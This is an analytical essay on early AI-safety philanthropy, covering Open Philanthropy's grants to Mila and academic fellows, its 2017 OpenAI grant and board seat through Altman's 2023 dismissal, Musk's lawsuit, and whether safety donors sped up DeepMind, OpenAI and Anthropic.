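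Open Philanthropy asked Bengio how much extra money he could use for safety research and gave him the full amount, $400,000 a year. Pineau and Precup shared another $200,000 a year. The institute, now called Mila, was already well funded. Google had recently given a team there $3.36 million, according to *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Within months of the award, Pineau was running Facebook's new laboratory in Montreal and Precup was running DeepMind's, although both stayed at McGill University.

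Bengio was already interested in safety by then. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, an online discussion from 2017, someone who had met him three years earlier recalled that he had been "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" and thought an FLI conference had changed his mind. Another participant partly credited David Krueger, a student who organised meetings on AI safety at the institute. These are online commenters' recollections, but they suggest that the grant did not create Bengio's interest.

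Bengio's interest in AI safety did not go very deep. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published in 2019 and accepted its argument intellectually. But he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and was "quite content to continue" making deep learning better at reasoning. In an interview with Obsolete, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he admitted that he had not paid much attention to Krueger's concerns in those years either.

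After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures, then grew more impressed over the next month or two. He had spent two years on a method that might supply the reasoning it lacked, and he began to think the remaining gap could close quickly. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in five to 20 years. In spring 2023 he signed an open letter calling for more caution about systems stronger than GPT-4, and began to read more about safety.

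He criticized himself more harshly in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), an open letter to researchers, writing that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning" because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

Neither account mentions the grant. Bengio describes 2017 to 2022 as years of work on reasoning, medicine, climate change and discrimination, which suggests that the grant was not important. Open Philanthropy had planned to decide in 2020 whether to renew its support, but it seems not to have renewed it then. Its next grant to Mila, in 2021, was $237,931 for research on whether AI could be conscious, and it later gave a further $2 million for safety research.

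The best argument that the grant influenced Bengio is that people seldom notice everything that influences them. Regular conversations with Open Philanthropy and the presence of students who cared about safety may have made him more willing to reconsider when the evidence changed. In his 2023 essay, he thanks Krueger and Sören Mindermann, who had both worked on alignment for years. But Krueger was at the institute before the grant, and Bengio gives far more weight to a chatbot and a book by Russell. If any early grant deserves some credit for his change of mind, CHAI's is a better candidate, since Russell wrote the book while running that centre, though he would probably have written it anyway.

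This question became more important when Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal, in June 2025. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), and the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in October 2026. LawZero is trying to build an AI that makes honest predictions but has no goals of its own. It could judge whether another AI's planned action is dangerous and block it. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that LawZero had published a formal safety case for this design in July. The design resembles the "tool" that Karnofsky had recommended to MIRI in 2012. LawZero has not yet shown that its system can reliably supervise the most capable models.

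LawZero has attracted about $240 million, so if the 2017 grant deserves 1% of the credit, it brought in as much money for safety as it cost. But Bengio's own account offers little support for giving it even that much credit.

### Did academics relabel their existing work?

After FLI's competition, Open Philanthropy had worried that applicants were describing their usual research as AI safety. Its own grants were open to the same objection. By 2021, robustness research in machine learning had produced many papers and had plenty of other funders. A professor could use a safety grant to pay for an existing project and spend the money this freed on something else. Open Philanthropy would have had difficulty telling whether this had happened, since Levine and Dragan had promised only a fifth of their time and recipients could generally change their topics.

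Some fellows' plans also had little obvious connection with safety. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* describes Gomez as looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. He was also interested in AI ethics, but Cohere, the company he co-founded that year, builds and sells AI.

The official descriptions of the fellows give a rough measure of how the programme changed. None of the seven descriptions from 2018 mentions aligning AI with human values or wishes. One does in each of the next three classes, which had eight, ten and five fellows. In the class Open Philanthropy chose next, in 2022, seven of the eleven descriptions used the language of alignment. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so it cannot explain the increase. Perhaps more students had become interested in the problem, or applicants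 had learned which words the funder liked. The later careers of the 2022 fellows favour the first explanation. For example, Adam Gleave runs a safety research group, and Cassidy Laidlaw led the work on AssistanceZero.

Of the professors, Liang most clearly changed direction while the grants were running. Kolter also changed direction by working on chatbots, but he did so when chatbots became important, as did many researchers without such grants. Steinhardt was committed to safety before he became a professor, so he had no need to relabel other work as safety research. According to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, his grant was for hiring students, which probably added more to the field than paying an established robustness group to continue.

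The criticism that grants merely relabelled existing work as safety research applies best to the 2021 robustness grants, which supported good scientists who would mostly have done similar work without the money. Those grants were probably unsuccessful, as was the 2017 grant to Montreal, despite Yoshua Bengio's later work on AI safety. The fellowships and the support for Percy Liang probably succeeded, because they helped people who were still deciding what to work on, and a few of those people now do research that AI companies and governments use.

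## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and the board seat that came with it

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory just over a year old. This was more than three times what Open Philanthropy had already given to CHAI, MIRI, FHI and FLI combined. It wanted influence over an organisation that was trying to build powerful AI, and the grant put Holden Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. A former Open Philanthropy employee later succeeded him, and in November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take him back, and she lost her seat.

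### The terms and OpenAI's budget

The grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that Karnofsky and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

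OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader proposal. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, later recalled that Altman would have loved to have Open Philanthropy involved but would not have minded a refusal. The published terms include no veto, no fixed period for Karnofsky on the board and no right to choose his successor.

OpenAI had less money than its launch publicity suggested. In December 2015 its backers, including Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon, announced commitments of $1 billion, but tax filings show that the nonprofit had received only $133.2 million by the end of 2021, according to TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI funding controversy*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million, so he and Open Philanthropy together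 supplied about half of the donations. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total budget was roughly $32 million. Open Philanthropy's yearly payment would have covered nearly a third of that.

### The written case for the grant

Open Philanthropy's argument went roughly as follows.

1. A few organisations outside universities and government were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, and they employed some of the best researchers. They would be essential to AI safety because they could give safety researchers a good place to work, make the subject more respectable and help shape policy once such AI was close.

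2. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best.

3. Close involvement with one of them would be among the most effective ways to increase the amount of safety work, both inside the organisation and elsewhere. It would also teach Open Philanthropy more about AI research and introduce it to leading scientists.

4. OpenAI was an especially suitable partner. Its leaders seemed to share Open Philanthropy's values but started from different assumptions, so each side could learn from the other. At its launch, for example, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might prove necessary to keep some breakthroughs secure.

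5. If transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on safety.

Open Philanthropy expected the money to do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It also doubted that anyone could plan well more than ten years ahead. A partnership could adapt to events, while a grant for one line of research might turn out to address the wrong problem.

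The judgement about OpenAI's importance was excellent. OpenAI had no commercial product in March 2017, and ChatGPT was more than five years away.

The argument was weaker on how a director would change what OpenAI did. Karnofsky could ask questions, persuade other directors and vote, but the rest of the board could outvote him. Influence would also be most valuable when OpenAI was close to building transformative AI, which might be long after the three-year grant ended.

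Personal ties made the decision harder for outsiders to trust. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and acknowledged that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the advice of its technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano. It also consulted other AI laboratories and safety groups. The friendships probably helped Karnofsky understand OpenAI, but they also gave him personal reasons to think well of it.

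### A nonprofit that needed billions

When the grant was made, OpenAI's leaders were beginning to think that donations could never pay for their plans. OpenAI (2024) writes in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. By that summer its leaders and Musk had agreed to create a for-profit company, but the talks failed in September because Musk wanted majority ownership and complete control. OpenAI adds in *The truth Elon left out* that in October Musk's representative, Shivon Zilis, asked for two more board seats for him as part of a commitment to remain a nonprofit. So within seven months of the grant, OpenAI's founders were bargaining over control of the board that Karnofsky had just joined. Musk left the board in February 2018.

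OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept legal control. That July Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than thirty times Open Philanthropy's grant.

This made the board seat more valuable, because the directors now controlled a company that might become enormously rich. But it also meant OpenAI no longer depended on Open Philanthropy's money, so the prospect of renewing the grant gave Karnofsky little bargaining power.

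Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, a competitor, and he cited a potential conflict of interest. He endorsed Helen Toner as his replacement. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and now worked at CSET, the Georgetown policy centre that Open Philanthropy also funded. As a director, Toner owed her duty to OpenAI's mission, not to her former employer, so Open Philanthropy's influence was at most indirect from then on.

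The table shows how the board changed.

| Date | Directors | Link with Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever, Shivon Zilis | Karnofsky ran it |
| Early November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Helen Toner | Toner had worked there |
| Late November 2023 | D'Angelo, Larry Summers, Bret Taylor | No formal link |
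| October 2025 | Altman, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, Taylor | Kolter had received a research grant |

The last row follows OpenAI's own list, which Longterm Wiki's *Sue Desmond-Hellmann on Foundation board* reproduces.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but giving no examples. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left earlier that year and had not been replaced, so each of the six remaining votes mattered more. If a supporter of Altman had held Toner's seat, the board would have split three to three and he would presumably have kept his job.

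A month earlier, CSET had published a paper by Toner and two colleagues about how governments and companies can make their promises believable. One way is to make a sacrifice that an insincere party would avoid. As an example, they contrasted Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which had pushed other companies to hurry. Altman complained to Toner that the criticism could hurt OpenAI while American regulators were investigating it, and she apologised. Toner later alleged that he then lied to other directors to try to remove her. A person familiar with Altman's view said he admitted handling the matter clumsily but denied trying to manipulate the board.

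The paper escalated a conflict that had already begun. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, who had been chief technology officer, testified that Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Toner also had complaints, including that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. One commenter in the EA Forum discussion *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* assumed that Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had persuaded Sutskever to act. Sutskever's testimony makes it more likely that much of the impetus came from inside the company.

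More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft, its main investor. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Commenters on *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* noted that both had close ties to effective altruism, the movement from which Open Philanthropy had grown.

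A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the speed of its work. If so, Toner's most important vote was not directly about safety, though directors cannot oversee safety if they do not trust what the chief executive tells them. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures on several occasions.

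### Safety staff leave, and the nonprofit becomes rich

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". John Schulman, a co-founder who worked on alignment, left for Anthropic in August. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October, when it dissolved the group he led, which advised on preparing for general AI.

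Nobody can know whether Toner would have prevented any of this if she had stayed. Karnofsky was still a director when the Amodeis and several other safety-minded researchers left to start Anthropic, so having a sympathetic director had not been enough to keep such people at OpenAI before.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its for-profit arm with a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. The change removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake of about 26%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had examined the plans for a year and obtained commitments about how the new structure would work. Under these commitments, the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, so it is not directly accountable to the company's investors.

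The stake has made the nonprofit extremely rich. *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that the foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion in shares and rights to shares. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), its chair, Bret Taylor, said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on disease research, AI resilience, jobs and community programmes, which is about 0.6% of its assets. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is a public charity.

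Only part of the money will go to AI safety. In June Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this work. The programme covers model safety, biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which the foundation now considers only one part of the problem.

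In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. He can attend meetings of the company's board but not vote. He also advises the US government on AI, where he must stay out of anything involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. Christiano is a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, which disclosed his ties to Karnofsky in 2017, but nothing suggests that the 2017 grant led to his appointment. He had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021.

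### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, the other large early donor, sued in 2024 to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. He argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had paid for into a business that enriched them. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the 2025 restructuring and the removal of both men from their posts. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken it over and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

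OpenAI replied that the donations came without conditions and that it needed investors to compete with Google DeepMind. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, OpenAI's lawyers also argued that the gifts were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, which would have required OpenAI to use them for a particular purpose.

Several witnesses at the trial in Oakland described how OpenAI had treated safety and its mission. Piedmont Exedra reported that former safety employee Rosie Campbell, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, and an expert on nonprofits all suggested that OpenAI was failing to carry out its mission properly.

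The jury did not decide whether they were right. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that they concluded he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 and had missed a three-year deadline. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case.

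Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) confirms that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. The appeal will still be difficult, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported this finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). News reports up to early December 2026 do not mention a ruling on the appeal.

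The courts have therefore not decided whether a gift to OpenAI's nonprofit limited what its leaders could do later. Open Philanthropy's grant was for general support, so it would probably have been no better a basis for a lawsuit than Musk's donations.

### Open Philanthropy's three questions

In 2017 Open Philanthropy named three questions it would use to follow up the grant. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one before deciding whether to renew. It did not promise to publish the reviews, and none has appeared, so the public record allows only partial answers to the three questions. Open Philanthropy made no further grant to OpenAI, but this does not show that it was disappointed, because by the end of the three years Microsoft's investment had removed most of the need for more funding from it.

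It is unclear whether the partnership changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought. Some of what OpenAI did while Karnofsky was a director matched what he had planned to argue for. Christiano's team did important early work on RLHF, the training method later used for ChatGPT. In 2018 OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI before OpenAI did. But Christiano was already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, and there is no public evidence that Karnofsky shaped the charter. Open Philanthropy has not explained how the partnership changed its own thinking.

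**Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI groups?** It was, and it still is in 2026.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements with OpenAI's leaders about the main risks from AI. By the end of 2023 a former Open Philanthropy employee on OpenAI's board had voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Six months before the dismissal, Altman had signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The dispute seems to have been more about whether the directors could rely on him than about whether AI was dangerous.

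### What the seat changed

When someone asked on the EA Forum how Open Philanthropy had used its influence on the board, the most informative reply came from Moskovitz, who had talked to Karnofsky and reread some of their messages from 2016. He wrote that it was "pretty tough in board dynamics generally to clearly establish counterfactual influence", and that he was not sure what anyone could legally disclose. He said in general terms that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them.

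That is plausible, and a good director may do most of his work in private conversations that leave no record. But Open Philanthropy could give the same explanation if Karnofsky had achieved nothing. It could have made its claim easier to test by writing down in 2017 a few decisions it hoped to influence, even if it kept the list private until later.

In a January 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about grants that might do harm. Karnofsky accepted that faster progress in AI was bad in itself because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also said the grant was a separate matter from OpenAI's overall effect because much of its purpose was to take part in early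 decisions, though he did not name a decision he had changed.

In Patel's published transcript, Karnofsky denies that this was among Open Philanthropy's better grants, but the rest of the sentence reads as if he had said it was. He most likely said, or meant to say, that it was, since he had just rejected the idea that the grant did more harm than good. Either way, he was speaking ten months before the dismissal, and his wife was the president of a competing company.

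Critics think the seat had downsides beyond its $30 million cost. One commenter in the EA Forum's *Sam Altman Open AI Discussion Thread* argued that effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility without good enough reason to trust him, and had then avoided criticising him or OpenAI. Toner's apology for her paper is a good example of how the seat could discourage criticism. If she had been an independent scholar, she could have defended a mild criticism of OpenAI, but as a director she had to consider its effect on the organisation.

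The board seat demonstrably mattered only once, in the vote to dismiss Altman, and only if Toner's vote counts as a result of the grant. The grant cost about $4.5 million for each year that Karnofsky or Toner was on the board, which would have been cheap if private advice from either of them had prevented one serious mistake. On the public evidence, though, the partnership was unsuccessful, regardless of how the money affected the speed of AI development.

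The grant was still a reasonable bet in 2017, because Open Philanthropy identified an organisation that would become extremely important and bought a vote on its board for very little. Better terms would probably not have preserved the influence it bought. A right to choose Karnofsky's successor might have kept an ally on the board for longer, but in November 2023 the directors had the legal authority they needed to remove Altman. They lost because employees and investors were willing to follow him elsewhere, and no agreement between a donor and a nonprofit could have prevented that.

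## Did early safety money speed up the building of advanced AI?

Three leading AI companies had early help from people who feared advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, DeepMind's founders met their first major investor through MIRI's conference, and Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among Anthropic's first investors. Critics therefore accuse the early safety donors of speeding up the building of advanced AI, which would be worse than wasting their money. Their argument has four steps.

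1. People worried about AI helped AI companies to start or grow.
2. Because of that help, powerful AI arrived sooner.
3. Faster progress left less time to learn how to make AI safe.
4. The lost time did more damage than the donors' safety work did good.

In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, described the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen's view that effective altruists' worry about AI had helped create DeepMind and OpenAI, and so sped up the whole field. Nielsen considered this one of the largest effects of that worry. Berger did not endorse this view, and he did not think the effect was clearly bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky has been much harsher, writing that the harm from launching OpenAI outweighed everything else its founders had done in their lives.

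*What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023) separates direct funding of AI companies from looser help, such as conferences, research training and job recommendations. The direct funding is easier to measure, and the OpenAI grant is the only large part of it that was a gift rather than an investment.

### How much of OpenAI's work the grant paid for

OpenAI's cloud bill suggests a 2017 budget of roughly $32 million, but the tax data in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* put it at $28.7 million. At the lower figure, $30 million would have funded OpenAI for twelve and a half months.

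But Open Philanthropy promised the money in three yearly payments of $10 million, and OpenAI's costs were rising fast. The last column below shows what OpenAI would have had left if it had spent the same amounts without the grant, assuming one payment arrived each year.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Net assets without the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million | $2.6 million |
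| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million | −$2.9 million |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million | −$17.8 million |

Without the grant, OpenAI would have run short of money around the end of 2017. By the end of 2018 it would have needed another $17.8 million, about four months' spending at that year's rate. The gap would have been $27.8 million, or six and a half months' spending, if Open Philanthropy was the unnamed donor who pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. That $20 million is exactly what Open Philanthropy still owed after its first payment.

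The delay would have been longest if nobody had replaced the money and OpenAI had shut down for the months it would have covered. A payment of $10 million covered 4.2 months of OpenAI's spending in 2017 and 2.3 months in 2018. If OpenAI spent at least as much in 2019 as in 2018, the three payments together covered at most about nine months.

Some of that time would have mattered a great deal. In emails that OpenAI later published, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in June 2017 that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. The next month he proposed increasing OpenAI's stock of graphics processors from 600 to 5,000, which would cost $17 million to $18 million over the following year. One payment from Open Philanthropy would have covered more than half of that cost.

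### Would someone else have paid?

The lower bound depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere. Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the money at "effectively 0%" in the online discussion where he described Karnofsky's work on the board. He thought OpenAI would most likely have created its for-profit company and raised money from investors sooner. Its other donors might also have given more.

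Another participant in the same online discussion replied that research money pays for chances at a breakthrough, and that a laboratory can run out of money before it gets lucky. He compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and one ball in a hundred is a result impressive enough to attract a huge investment. The 30 draws funded by the grant would have a 26% chance of success on their own (1 − 0.99^30). But OpenAI received about $133 million in donations in total. The chance of success is 74% with 133 draws and 64% with the 103 draws funded by other donors, so with these invented odds the grant adds about nine percentage points. If OpenAI had failed altogether, the delay could have been much longer than nine months.

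Moskovitz thought the analogy was poor. He had been a director of Vicarious, another AI research company, where investors responded to an exciting story and to smaller milestones. A laboratory with weaker results might therefore raise less money on worse terms, but it would not necessarily fail.

Documents and testimony from the 2026 trial partly support both men. Musk had agreed in early 2016 to give $20 million a year for three years, but by August 2017 his money manager was holding back the usual quarterly payment of $5 million, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI* reports that OpenAI then aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under half of that. Altman testified that it had "an extremely short runway of cash". He had reason to stress this, since his defence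 was that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Even so, the missed target suggests that $30 million in donations would have been hard to replace quickly.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Musk in January 2018 that wealthy people had some appetite for donating to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investing in it. By August OpenAI had a draft agreement for investors, and in December Altman expected it to have enough money for about two years. Altman had also lent OpenAI $10 million at the beginning, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. When Musk left the board, OpenAI announced several new donors, including Tallinn, and a larger contribution from Reid Hoffman.

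One exhibit suggests that Open Philanthropy may have slowed OpenAI down. In September 2017, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis told him that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had possibly offered more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. This account is third-hand, and nobody has published an offer. But if Open Philanthropy's money helped OpenAI put off taking investment, the grant may have delayed the much larger sums that paid for its later models. The lower bound on the speed-up from the grant is therefore zero or slightly negative.

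A reasonable guess is that the grant put OpenAI one or two months ahead. Without it, OpenAI would have had to find $18 million to $28 million during a difficult year. But it was already talking to people who wanted to invest, and Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019 would have let it catch up on most of what it had missed.

The effect on the whole field was probably smaller, because other companies were working on the same problems. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, in June 2017. But some of OpenAI's progress helped its rivals. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned in January 2018 that Google could easily copy OpenAI's published advances and apply them at a larger scale. And if OpenAI had been a month slower, the commercial race that ChatGPT set off in 2022 might well have started about a month later.

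### DeepMind's first investor

The indirect help came earlier and may have mattered more. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, when they were looking for money to build a general AI. Peter Thiel, then one of MIRI's main donors, met them through the event and became their first major investor. MIRI's Canadian branch had already given Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence.

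Critics often mention Tallinn too. He has pointed out that he was not part of DeepMind's first investment round. His fund invested in the two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, which Google bought in 2014.

Few investors took general AI seriously in 2010, so an introduction to one who did was valuable. But Thiel was already interested in the subject and might have met the founders through someone else. Hassabis had a doctorate in neuroscience and had run a computer games company, which would have helped him with other investors. MIRI probably saved DeepMind months of searching, and there is some chance that the company would have failed without its help. Without DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg would probably still have worked on AI, but perhaps not together or with the same freedom.

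### Why Musk and Altman started OpenAI

DeepMind's sale also gave Musk a reason to found a competitor. According to Fortune (2026), he told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI began with a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines. Musk's emails from the time support the general point. He wanted to call the new laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind. In November 2015 he wrote that "action should follow belief" if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence.

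Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influenced both Musk and Altman before they co-founded OpenAI. Musk recommended the book publicly in August 2014 and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. That May he told Musk by email that nobody could realistically stop people from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. In June he proposed a laboratory that would build "the first general AI" with safety as "a first-class requirement". He suggested that he, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz govern it, and Musk agreed to the whole proposal.

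Altman later said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Alton's *The end is nigh*. He may have been partly teasing, since he said this years afterwards and Yudkowsky is one of OpenAI's fiercest critics. But few other people were writing about general AI in the years before OpenAI. Altman recalled that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to work on general AI (Fortune, 2025).

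The link through the Puerto Rico meeting in January 2015 is weaker. Musk attended and then gave FLI $10 million, but he had already been warning about AI for months, and Altman's emails show no sign that the meeting influenced him. The meeting may have helped Musk meet researchers and see that respectable scientists shared his concern.

All this testimony needs some caution. Musk was suing OpenAI and wanted the jury to see him as a founder whose partners had betrayed him. He said he would have created something like OpenAI on his own, as Robertson (2026) reported from the courtroom. Lawyers disputed how much safety had mattered to him, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial*. In a 2023 text message quoted by Fortune (2026), Altman told Musk that he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without him, but Altman was trying to soothe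 an angry former partner.

Still, the 2015 emails predate the dispute, and in them both men describe AI as dangerous and propose to build it first. People who already thought this way had learned much of it from writers the early donors supported. Musk himself acknowledged that the effort might backfire when he asked Nvidia for an early supercomputer in 2016. He described OpenAI's aim as safe AI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

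The case that the early gifts to MIRI and FHI sped up AI is therefore stronger than the case that the $30 million grant did. The same books and essays also persuaded Karnofsky, Russell and most of the first safety researchers, so a donor could hardly have produced one effect without the other.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders, who included Dario and Daniela Amodei and Chris Olah, had all worked at OpenAI. They started the company in 2021 to build powerful AI with more attention to safety. Several of them had close ties to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, now works at Anthropic.

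Several people who funded AI safety invested in Anthropic, though Open Philanthropy's early grants did not fund it. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and Moskovitz also took part. The round raised $124 million, four times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In 2022 FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by the prominent effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million. FTX collapsed that year, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

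Anthropic's founders had led much of the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, so other investors would probably have backed them. The FTX money would have been harder to replace, because it made up most of the 2022 round and came before ChatGPT had shown ordinary investors what language models could do. Safety-minded investors probably let Anthropic build large models at least several months sooner.

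Dario Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it can start a "race to the top", in which one developer adopts better safety practices and its competitors feel pressure to match them. The best evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which tied stronger precautions to more dangerous abilities. In 2025 Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

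Joe Carlsmith gives a careful defence of Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote it in November 2025, after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, when he was about to start work at Anthropic. He accepts that the company adds to the race and brings powerful AI closer. He thinks this matters less than what a leading company can do for safety, such as showing how to test for danger, sharing evidence of it and supporting sensible regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm, and he worries that it employs too many of the people who care about safety.

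Yoshua Bengio drew the opposite conclusion in his 2026 open letter, where he urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Some recent evidence supports him. A race to the top depends on competitors following, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its most demanding commitment, partly because its rivals were not making similar promises. It had promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee adequate protections.

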